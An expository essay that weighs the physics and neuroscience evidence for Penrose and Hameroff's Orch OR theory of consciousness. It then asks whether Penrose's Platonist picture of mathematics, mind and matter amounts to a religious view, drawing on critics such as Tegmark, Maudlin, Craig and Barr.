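Superpositions are fragile because anything that interacts with a superposed object can carry away information about where it is. Physicists call the resulting loss of quantum behaviour decoherence. A grain of dust in water, superposed in two places a centimetre apart, would lose the superposition at its first collision with a water molecule. Such a collision may exchange very little energy, so decoherence is usually much faster than friction.

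Max Tegmark, who believes that the universe is a mathematical structure, calculated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain would decohere (*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, 1999). If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of its membrane at once. Collisions with other ions and with water would end this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, he considered a kink in the electrical polarisation that can travel along the tube, with a charge of about a thousand electrons. The nearest ion in the surrounding fluid would destroy a superposition of two positions of the kink in about 10^-13 seconds. Thinking and speaking take far longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second, so he concluded that the brain works classically.

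Tegmark also argued that a better-protected quantum system in the brain would not make consciousness quantum. If conscious perceptions correspond to patterns of neural firing, the system would have to interact with neurons, which decohere constantly.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that the theory Tegmark had refuted was not Orch OR. In Orch OR, tubulins are in two states at once and their nuclei shift by only about 10^-15 metres, whereas Tegmark assumed a kink in two places 24 nanometres apart. They also replaced the charge of the kink with the weaker electric dipole of a tubulin and allowed for how the surrounding water reduces electrical forces. These changes raised the calculated decoherence time to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds. They suggested that a gel of the protein actin, which sometimes surrounds microtubules, could keep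 ions away and raise it further to between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds, long enough for Orch OR.

They also noticed that Tegmark's formula gives shorter times at lower temperatures, although cooling normally protects quantum states. *Quantum Models of Mind* identifies a mistake in how they treat temperature in this part of their reply.

Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark calculated the wrong superposition, but their own calculation uses the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas Orch OR needs at least 20 billion tubulins in one joint superposition. An ion near any one of these tubulins can destroy the joint superposition, which would therefore decohere much faster than a single tubulin. Larger shifts of the nuclei might solve the problem of blurring, but they would shorten the decoherence time further, because the two are inversely proportional in Hagan and colleagues' formula.

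By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose were relying more on experiments. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Tsukuba, Japan, had found that single microtubules, normally very good insulators, conduct electricity much better when an alternating current has certain frequencies, from kilohertz to gigahertz. The conductance increased with the length of the tube. Hameroff and Penrose took these results as clear evidence of quantum states at brain temperature, and inferred from a resonance at 10 kilohertz that such states last 10^-4 seconds. But a resonance does not show how long a superposition lasts, or even that there is one, since classical objects such as tuning forks also resonate.

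They also cited photosynthesis, in which energy seems to take several paths through a protein at once. This shows that warm living matter can have quantum effects, but these last around a trillionth of a second and involve very few molecules.

Penrose and Hameroff also proposed a version of Orch OR in which a superposition needs to last only 10^-8 seconds. Two vibrations with slightly different frequencies, such as 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, produce a slow beat of 40 cycles per second, as two nearly matched violin strings do, and conscious moments would follow the beat. This version requires a superposition over about a billion neurons, one per cent of the brain, because under Penrose's formula a superposition must involve more mass to collapse sooner.

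### Drugs, anaesthetics and ultraviolet light

One can also test Orch OR by interfering with microtubules and observing the effect on consciousness. In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that gout patients take colchicine, a drug that stops microtubules from reassembling, without losing consciousness. Penrose and Hameroff answered that colchicine does not pass from the blood into the brain, and that microtubules in neurons are stable and do not need to reassemble. They added that animals whose brains receive the drug directly suffer severe mental impairment.

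This answer defeats the objection, but the animal experiments do not support Orch OR in particular. Neurons use microtubules to carry materials to their synapses, so damage to the microtubules would impair thinking even if no quantum effects occurred inside them.

Anaesthetics offer a more specific test, because they remove consciousness while leaving much of the brain's other activity intact. Hameroff thinks they do this by binding inside tubulin and disrupting its dipoles. The 2014 review cites an experiment in which researchers anaesthetised tadpoles with anthracene, whose fluorescence showed where it went. The tadpoles' stillness appeared to depend on the drug binding to microtubules in their brains.

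In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues at Wellesley College published a related test in rats. They reasoned that if isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, works through microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might weaken its effect. They injected rats with such a drug, epothilone B, and measured how long the animals took under isoflurane to lose the reflex that turns them upright when they are on their backs. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average, a large effect of about 1.9 standard deviations. The researchers found that this was not due to the rats getting used to isoflurane.

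The result is good evidence that microtubules are involved in how isoflurane works. It is much weaker evidence for quantum states, because epothilone B could also change the effect of an anaesthetic by altering the shape of neurons or the transport inside them. Other targets matter for other anaesthetics. For example, mice with one altered receptor for the neurotransmitter GABA are much less sensitive to propofol and etomidate. A better test of Orch OR would compare drugs that have the same effect on transport but different effects on the supposed quantum states, if such drugs can be found.

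In another 2024 study, Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues looked directly at quantum effects in tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. When many molecules share one packet of energy, they can release it much faster together than any of them would alone, an effect called superradiance. The researchers calculated that more than 100,000 tryptophans in a microtubule could release energy together in this way. They then found that tubulins re-emitted a larger fraction of the light when assembled into microtubules, as the theory predicts.

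This is evidence of a cooperative quantum effect in microtubules that persists at ordinary temperatures. But the effect was produced by shining ultraviolet light on purified protein, and it ends within billionths of a second. It displaces no mass, so it has no bearing on collapse by gravity. A defender of Orch OR can say that it makes other quantum effects in microtubules less surprising, but the theory needs a superposition that lasts longer and involves far more matter.

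Wiest (2025) nevertheless argued in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* that experiments now support a quantum basis for consciousness in microtubules. He relies on both the anaesthetic and the physical studies, and adds that a single quantum state would explain why a person's experiences are unified. New Scientist (2024) more cautiously reported "tentative evidence" that quantum states can last in the brain and that anaesthetics affect them. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) accepts that Penrose's version of collapse remains possible, but finds a wide gap between effects in microtubules and phenomena such as perception and self-awareness.

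Penrose made the argument from unity before the experiments, in *Shadows of the Mind*, where he said that a single mind requires quantum coherence across much of the brain. The vision scientist Stanley Klein disagreed. In *Is Quantum Mechanics Relevant To Understanding Consciousness?* (1995), he notes that ordinary signals cross from one neuron to the next in a couple of milliseconds, so coordinated activity can spread over the brain in about ten milliseconds. He also could not see how a quantum state would cross the gap between neurons at a synapse. Hameroff and Penrose answer that quantum effects could pass between neurons through gap junctions, but in 2014 they listed this as untested.

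Klein had never come across a finding about the mind that clever classical models could not in principle explain. Penrose thought experiments by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet provided one. Penrose allowed half a second for a person to become aware of a stimulus and another second for a voluntary act, so a conscious response would take at least a second and a half. People react faster than that, so he suspected that quantum effects upset the normal order of events. Klein replied that the half second applies only to barely noticeable stimuli, and that Libet's subjects were aware of deciding to move about 200 milliseconds before they moved. A realistic total is 300 to 400 milliseconds, which requires no new physics.

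### Random or non-computable

Even if the mirror's superposition collapsed on the predicted timescale and superpositions in microtubules lasted for 25 milliseconds, these experiments would not establish the non-computable physics Penrose wants. In the present version of his theory, the moment of collapse is random, like the decay of a radioactive atom, and standard quantum theory makes the result random too. Hameroff and Penrose say only that a non-computable rule *could* determine the result.

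Maudlin thinks random collapse is a problem for Penrose. If mathematicians' conclusions depended on when collapses happened in their brains, mathematicians would disagree at random. Since they mostly agree, their conclusions must not depend on the timing. One could then replace Penrose's collapses with those of a computable theory and get the same mathematics. Penrose can avoid this conclusion only if the results of the collapses are not really random, and there is no experimental evidence of that so far.

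We can imagine an experiment that would test for non-computable physics. In the universe whose single lamp shows which programs stop, physicists could check the lamp against programs whose behaviour they had already worked out. A long series of matches would be evidence for a non-computable law, although a finite series could never prove it. Similarly, collapses in some device might follow a pattern connected with a problem that no algorithm can solve. But Penrose has not said what the pattern would be, so experimenters do not know what to look for.

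## Whether the picture is religious

Penrose has kept his picture of three worlds for more than thirty years, although no experiment has found the non-computable physics that he expects to link brains with minds. He also believes that people can perceive eternal truths. It is reasonable to wonder whether such a view belongs to religion rather than science, but the answer depends on what makes a view religious, or nearly so. There are at least five possibilities:

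- It includes a realm outside space and time.
- Its supporters hold it more firmly than the evidence warrants.
- It makes goodness, beauty or purpose part of reality, and not just of human opinion.
- Its supporters revere the mysteries of existence and do not expect to solve them.
- It includes a personal God, with thoughts and intentions, whom people might worship.

A view can have one of these features without the others. Many Buddhists do not believe in a creator, and a gambler's trust in a lucky number goes beyond the evidence without being religious.

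E. Brian Davies, a mathematician at King's College London, comes close to treating Platonism as a religion. *The blind worship of maths*, a Times Higher Education review of his book *Science in the Looking Glass*, says he "takes aim at those who worship mathematics", though "worship" is the reviewer's word and refers to mathematicians and physicists in general. Davies later wrote the article *Let Platonism Die*. According to *Reply to Davies* (2009), a blog post, he was indignant that several winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, had spoken up for Platonism, and he quickly dismissed mystical experience as nonsense. Penrose is one of the Platonists he has in mind. *Book Review*, about Davies's later book *Why Beliefs Matter*, mentions Penrose's claim that each mathematician has "a direct route to truth".

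### Eternal truths

*On mathematical Platonism* (2012) calls ordinary mathematical Platonism a "metaphysically circumscribed notion" because it concerns only things such as numbers and sets. A realm outside space and time may sound like heaven, but numbers, unlike a god, have no wishes and cause nothing. Many Platonists are not religious. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 19 per cent of philosophers chose theism, half the share that chose Platonism about abstract objects. Even if every theist was also a Platonist, about half of the Platonists did not believe in God.

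Penrose goes further than ordinary Platonists in thinking that people perceive mathematics and that it governs the physical world. Murphy (2020), in *Platonist Roger Penrose "Sees" Mathematical Truths*, quotes his belief that people who sense necessary truths achieve "a direct contact with Plato's world of mathematical concepts". Murphy connects this with a problem raised by the philosopher James Van Cleve. If someone says that some principles need no further justification, a religious believer could say the same of the principle that people are justified in believing whatever God seems to reveal to them.

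The comparison with revelation suits axioms better than theorems. If a mathematician says she can see that a theorem is true, others can ask for a proof and check it line by line, whereas someone who hears a prophet usually has no such check. But every proof starts from axioms. If Penrose doubts the axiom of choice and a colleague finds it obvious, they are like two people with conflicting revelations, because neither can prove the other wrong. The two mathematicians can still examine what follows from the axiom and change their minds. Many believers treat revelation as infallible, but Penrose accepts that mathematicians' insight can be mistaken.

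### Goodness, beauty and purpose

In his 1995 Cambridge lecture, Penrose said that one could well think of the Platonic world as containing other absolutes, such as the Good and the Beautiful, but that he would discuss only mathematics. The Good was the highest of Plato's forms. In the *Republic*, Plato compared it to the sun, which makes things visible and also makes them grow, and Christian thinkers later found it easy to identify the Good with God. If Penrose gave the Good a similar role, things would exist or behave as they do because it was good that they should, and his picture would be much closer to a religious one.

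But Penrose does not say that goodness governs anything, only that mathematics does. Adding goodness to the Platonic world would only mean that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks, which many atheists also believe. Murphy observes that Penrose has done no detailed work on beauty or goodness. Much of what he has said about them came in answer to interviewers, most of whom wanted support for their own religious or spiritual views.

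Penrose's remarks about purpose are harder to dismiss. In Errol Morris's 1991 film *A Brief History of Time*, he said that the universe has a purpose and is not there just by chance. Humanists UK's *Professor Sir Roger Penrose FRS, OM* quotes the passage, in which he rejects the view that the universe "just sort of computes" and that people find themselves in it by accident. In 2017 Steve Paulson, writing for Nautilus, asked him whether the universe had any inherent meaning, and Penrose replied, "Somehow, our consciousness is the reason the universe is here." He has also said that something about consciousness "might resonate with a religious perspective".

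These remarks are the most religious part of his outlook, because a purpose normally belongs to somebody. But Penrose does not say whose purpose it is, and he became less sure as the conversation with Paulson went on. He admitted that consciousness might be extremely rare and that one could imagine a universe with far more of it. Then he wondered whether he had the right word, asking, "Purpose—what does that mean?" The three worlds do not help to explain this purpose either. They include physical laws that lead to minds in a few places, but nothing that would make those minds the reason for the Big Bang.

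### What Penrose says about God

The Jewish Virtual Library's page *Roger Penrose* quotes Penrose as saying "I would say I'm an atheist" and that he does not believe in "established religions of any kind." William Lane Craig, an American philosopher who defends Christianity in public debates, says that Penrose calls himself an agnostic. Penrose could be both if an atheist is someone who does not believe in God and an agnostic is someone who does not claim to know whether God exists.

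Penrose publicly presents himself as a non-believer. He is a patron of Humanists UK, and in 2002 he was one of 43 scientists and philosophers who wrote to the British government to condemn the teaching of creationism in schools. He recommended Sam Harris's polemic *Letter to a Christian Nation* to people who, like him, "hold to no religious doctrine", though he sympathized somewhat with readers who might find it too uncompromising.

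Penrose discussed God at some length with Craig on a Christian radio programme in 2019. Premier Unbelievable reports that when the presenter brought up the astronomer Fred Hoyle's suggestion that "a superintellect has monkeyed with physics", Penrose answered, "I'm agnostic on that one." He said of God, "I'm not saying I deny it", but he did not see why God would explain very much, or why such a being should be conscious. He also declined to reject the idea that a person's consciousness becomes part of this being after death. That idea is hard to reconcile with his belief that every mind has a physical basis, but declining to reject it does not mean he holds it.

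He also recalled a visit to the Vatican in 2017, where he presented his theory that one universe follows another for ever. He was told there that, if the theory was right, God had created the whole succession, and he thought, "yes, from your perspective that is the right answer". Daniel Ray, who wrote the report for Premier Unbelievable, took this as a large concession to Craig. But the words "from your perspective" suggest that Penrose was agreeing only that a believer should say this, which doesn't commit him to believing it.

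The Gifford Lecture that Penrose gave at the University of St Andrews in 1992 might seem better evidence of a religious purpose. Adam Gifford, a Scottish judge who died in 1887, left money for lectures on natural theology, the attempt to learn about God by reason instead of revelation. According to Gifford Lectures' *Investigating Natural Theology*, he understood the subject very broadly, to include the foundations of morals and the relationship of people and the world to God. An early lecturer quoted his bequest as calling such knowledge "the means of man's highest well-being" (Gifford Lectures).

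But Gifford wanted the lecturers to treat the subject as "a strictly natural science", as Jones quotes him, without relying on miraculous revelation. He also allowed lecturers of any religion or none, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who was not a believer, gave the lectures at Glasgow in 1985. Penrose's title was *The Question of Physical Reality*, and the Gifford Lectures page describes his aim as a scientific explanation of consciousness. So Penrose's invitation shows that his subject interested people who care about natural theology, but it is little evidence of his own religious views.

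### A divine mind to unite the worlds

Craig thinks God would solve the mysteries that Penrose leaves open. In Reasonable Faith's *A Conversation With Sir Roger Penrose* (2019), he argues that if there is an infinite mind that knows everything, mathematical objects can be its thoughts and the physical world its creation. The world would then follow mathematical laws because its creator used mathematics as a blueprint, and God could have given people the ability to know mathematics. Craig traces the idea to Philo of Alexandria, a first-century Jewish philosopher who thought that a plan of the world existed first in the divine intellect. Since Penrose already accepts that minds exist, Craig told him, "it's a small step to postulate an omniscient mind" (Premier's *Celebrated cosmologist, Sir Roger Penrose, is challenged to believe in the God* (2019)).

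Craig does best at explaining how people could know about objects that have no effects. If one mind is the source of both mathematics and human reason, the match between mathematicians' beliefs and mathematical facts is no longer a coincidence. Ordinary Platonists have no comparably simple answer. He does less well at explaining why the physical world obeys these particular laws. A mind that knows everything would know all of mathematics, including the large part with no use in physics, so Craig also has to say why it chose the part that physics uses. In an earlier podcast, he admitted that theism "doesn't solve the mystery" of how brains give rise to minds, and argued only that minds are less surprising if the ultimate reality is a mind (Reasonable Faith).

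It is also unclear what calling mathematical truths God's thoughts adds. If God could have thought that 7 was not prime, the truths of arithmetic are not necessary. If God could not have thought so, the reason 7 is prime seems to lie in the number and not in the thinking. A theist can reply that God's nature determines these thoughts, but it is no easier to understand why God's nature should require 7 to be prime than why 7 is prime.

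The step from Penrose's view to an omniscient mind is also a large one. Every mind in his picture depends on something physical, which a mind that created matter could not do. Craig describes Penrose's worlds as "independent and unconnected", but Penrose told Kuhn that they are not independent, because each has a relation to the next. Craig does not need the solution himself, because he doubts that the mathematical realm it would explain exists. In the same earlier podcast, he said that mathematical truths could be reduced to truths of logic, or even to make-believe.

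Stephen Barr, a physicist at the University of Delaware, came to a similar conclusion in *The Atheism of the Gaps*, his review of *Shadows of the Mind* for First Things. Unlike most logicians, he accepts Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. He also agrees that all known physics is computable, so he thinks Penrose can remain a materialist only by hoping for laws that nobody has discovered. Barr writes that "materialism itself is now the faith of the 'gaps'", a reference to atheists' frequent charge that believers use God to fill gaps in scientific knowledge.

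Barr is right that Penrose's theory of the mind rests on undiscovered physics. But scientists can look for that physics, and Penrose has said roughly where to look. Barr's charge also depends on the argument from Gödel's theorem. If that argument fails, mathematical understanding leaves no gap for God or new physics to fill.

Barr's other criticism is more original. Penrose doubts that minds can exist without brains, because nobody has direct experience of such minds. Barr answers that nobody has direct experience of ideas without minds either, and that a mind able to grasp the whole Platonic world could not depend on a brain. The objection is fair if Penrose relies only on what people have experienced. But Penrose has another reason to tie minds to brains, since changes in a brain change the mind. There is no similar reason to tie arithmetic to minds, because 7 remains prime when people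 fall asleep or make mistakes. A Platonist can also deny that any mind has to grasp all of mathematics for all of it to be true.

Barr also corrects Penrose's account of his religious opponents. Penrose's position D, which he associates with mystics, is that science cannot explain the mind at all. Barr says that most people who believe in a spiritual element hold only that science cannot explain the mind *entirely*. He quotes the Catholic Catechism, which teaches that spirit and matter in a human being form a single nature. This view does not obviously fit any of Penrose's four positions.

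Barr considered his view testable and predicted that digital computers would never reproduce human intellect. He distinguished understanding from mechanically applying a known solution, but allowed that working out how to solve a new problem generally requires some insight. By that standard, the theorems Claude proved in 2026 count against both his prediction and Penrose's forecast.

### A universe made for discovery

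In his talks, Craig often uses another of Penrose's arguments, that life did not need a universe as orderly as this one. He calls it a devastating argument against using many universes to explain away design. But it also counts against a designer who wanted only life, because such a designer would not have needed so much order either.

In *Genesis of a Pythagorean Universe* (2014), Alexey Burov, a physicist at Fermilab near Chicago, and Lev Burov give the designer a different aim. They argue that the laws of nature are what they are so that conscious beings can discover them. They start from Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If so, people should expect to live in a typical structure among those that allow life. The Burovs estimate that laws could vary irregularly by about one part in a thousand without preventing life. A typical inhabited universe would therefore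 have laws that seemed elegant to about that accuracy but were messy beyond it.

Experiments agree with the predicted magnetism of the electron to about one part in 10^11. The Burovs add that physicists have found laws that work from about 10^-19 metres, the scale of the heaviest known particles, to 10^26 metres, the size of the observable universe. People did not need to understand either extreme to survive.

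This is a serious objection to Tegmark. Its weak point is the word "typical", because there is no agreed way to pick at random from infinitely many structures. If simple structures counted for more than complicated ones, we should expect elegant laws. The Burovs can reply that Tegmark would then have to explain why simple structures count for more.

The Burovs' next step is more doubtful. They argue that one can ask of any particular law why it holds rather than another, so only chaos or mind could be an ultimate explanation. Since they have ruled out chaos, they infer an "Absolute Mind". They reproduce Penrose's drawing and think its three mysteries suggest a single transcendental source. But a mind that prefers elegant and discoverable laws is also particular, and one can ask why it has these preferences. If the Burovs can say that mind needs no further explanation, a physicist can say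 the same about the final law. Penrose also expects a deeper reality behind the three worlds, but he does not say it is a mind.

### Hameroff and the soul

The spiritual claims associated with Orch OR come mainly from Stuart Hameroff. According to Nautilus, he talks openly about the possibility that the soul exists after death. With the alternative-medicine writer Deepak Chopra, he has suggested that when the heart stops, quantum information from the microtubules might pass into the structure of space-time and hold together there.

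Orch OR gives this idea little support, because a dying brain loses the organisation that the theory requires for a meaningful experience. Hameroff would have to explain what replaces the neurons. Penrose told Paulson that Hameroff's views on this "worry me a bit", and that Hameroff goes much further than he would. Penrose also dislikes New Age writers' use of quantum theory to support belief in the paranormal.

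Penrose holds that every collapse involves an element of "proto-consciousness". He gave Paulson the example of a speck of dust in two places at once, which soon has to be in one or the other. He called this a choice and wondered whether the universe or the speck made it, then said, "I have no idea." If the result of the collapse is random, as in standard quantum theory, "choice" is only a figure of speech. Penrose's idea of proto-consciousness also doesn't imply that anything survives death.

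### Mystery and faith

Penrose treats the mysteries in his picture as problems to be solved, but he does not expect to answer everything. When Kuhn asked him in 2025 why all of reality is as it is, he said he could not go very far towards answering such questions (Kuhn (2025), in *Roger Penrose and Me*). Believers often answer that God made it so.

Penrose could also be called a "mystic" in one sense of the word. Like Hut, the "mystic" among the three physicists who redrew Penrose's triangle, he expects insight from a future physics very unlike today's. Hut and his colleagues chose religious names for their positions because they thought the names described psychological attitudes that physicists share with members of every religion. Such names describe how physicists regard their theories, and do not show that Penrose is more religious than other physicists.

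The best case for calling the picture religious is that Penrose holds it more firmly than the evidence warrants. No discovery could count against the existence of the Platonic world. If physicists gave up general relativity, its mathematics would remain, and if mathematicians found a contradiction in their axioms, Penrose could say that the axioms described the Platonic world wrongly. He has also kept his view of minds and computers even though most logicians reject the argument for it.

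But no discovery could refute nominalism either, and nobody takes that to be a religion. Penrose's remarks about his own views are also not dogmatic. He openly calls three of his beliefs prejudices. He told Kuhn that *The Emperor's New Mind* "was a failure" in one respect, because it did not explain how quantum states could survive in the brain. He said of his reasoning from quantum theory to consciousness, "Whether it's taking the logic too far, I don't know." People on all sides of the argument about minds accuse one another of faith, as Barr does when he criticizes Penrose's materialism and Penrose does when he criticizes people who believe that minds are computers. The accusation is about how firmly somebody holds a view, and it fits a scientific or political opinion as easily as a religious one.

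The word "religious" fits Penrose's remarks about purpose better than it fits his three worlds. The worlds include no god who acts or could be worshipped, and they give no guidance on how to live. People learn about the Platonic world through proofs that others can check, not through revelation. "Metaphysical" is more accurate, because the view makes claims about what exists that experiments cannot settle.
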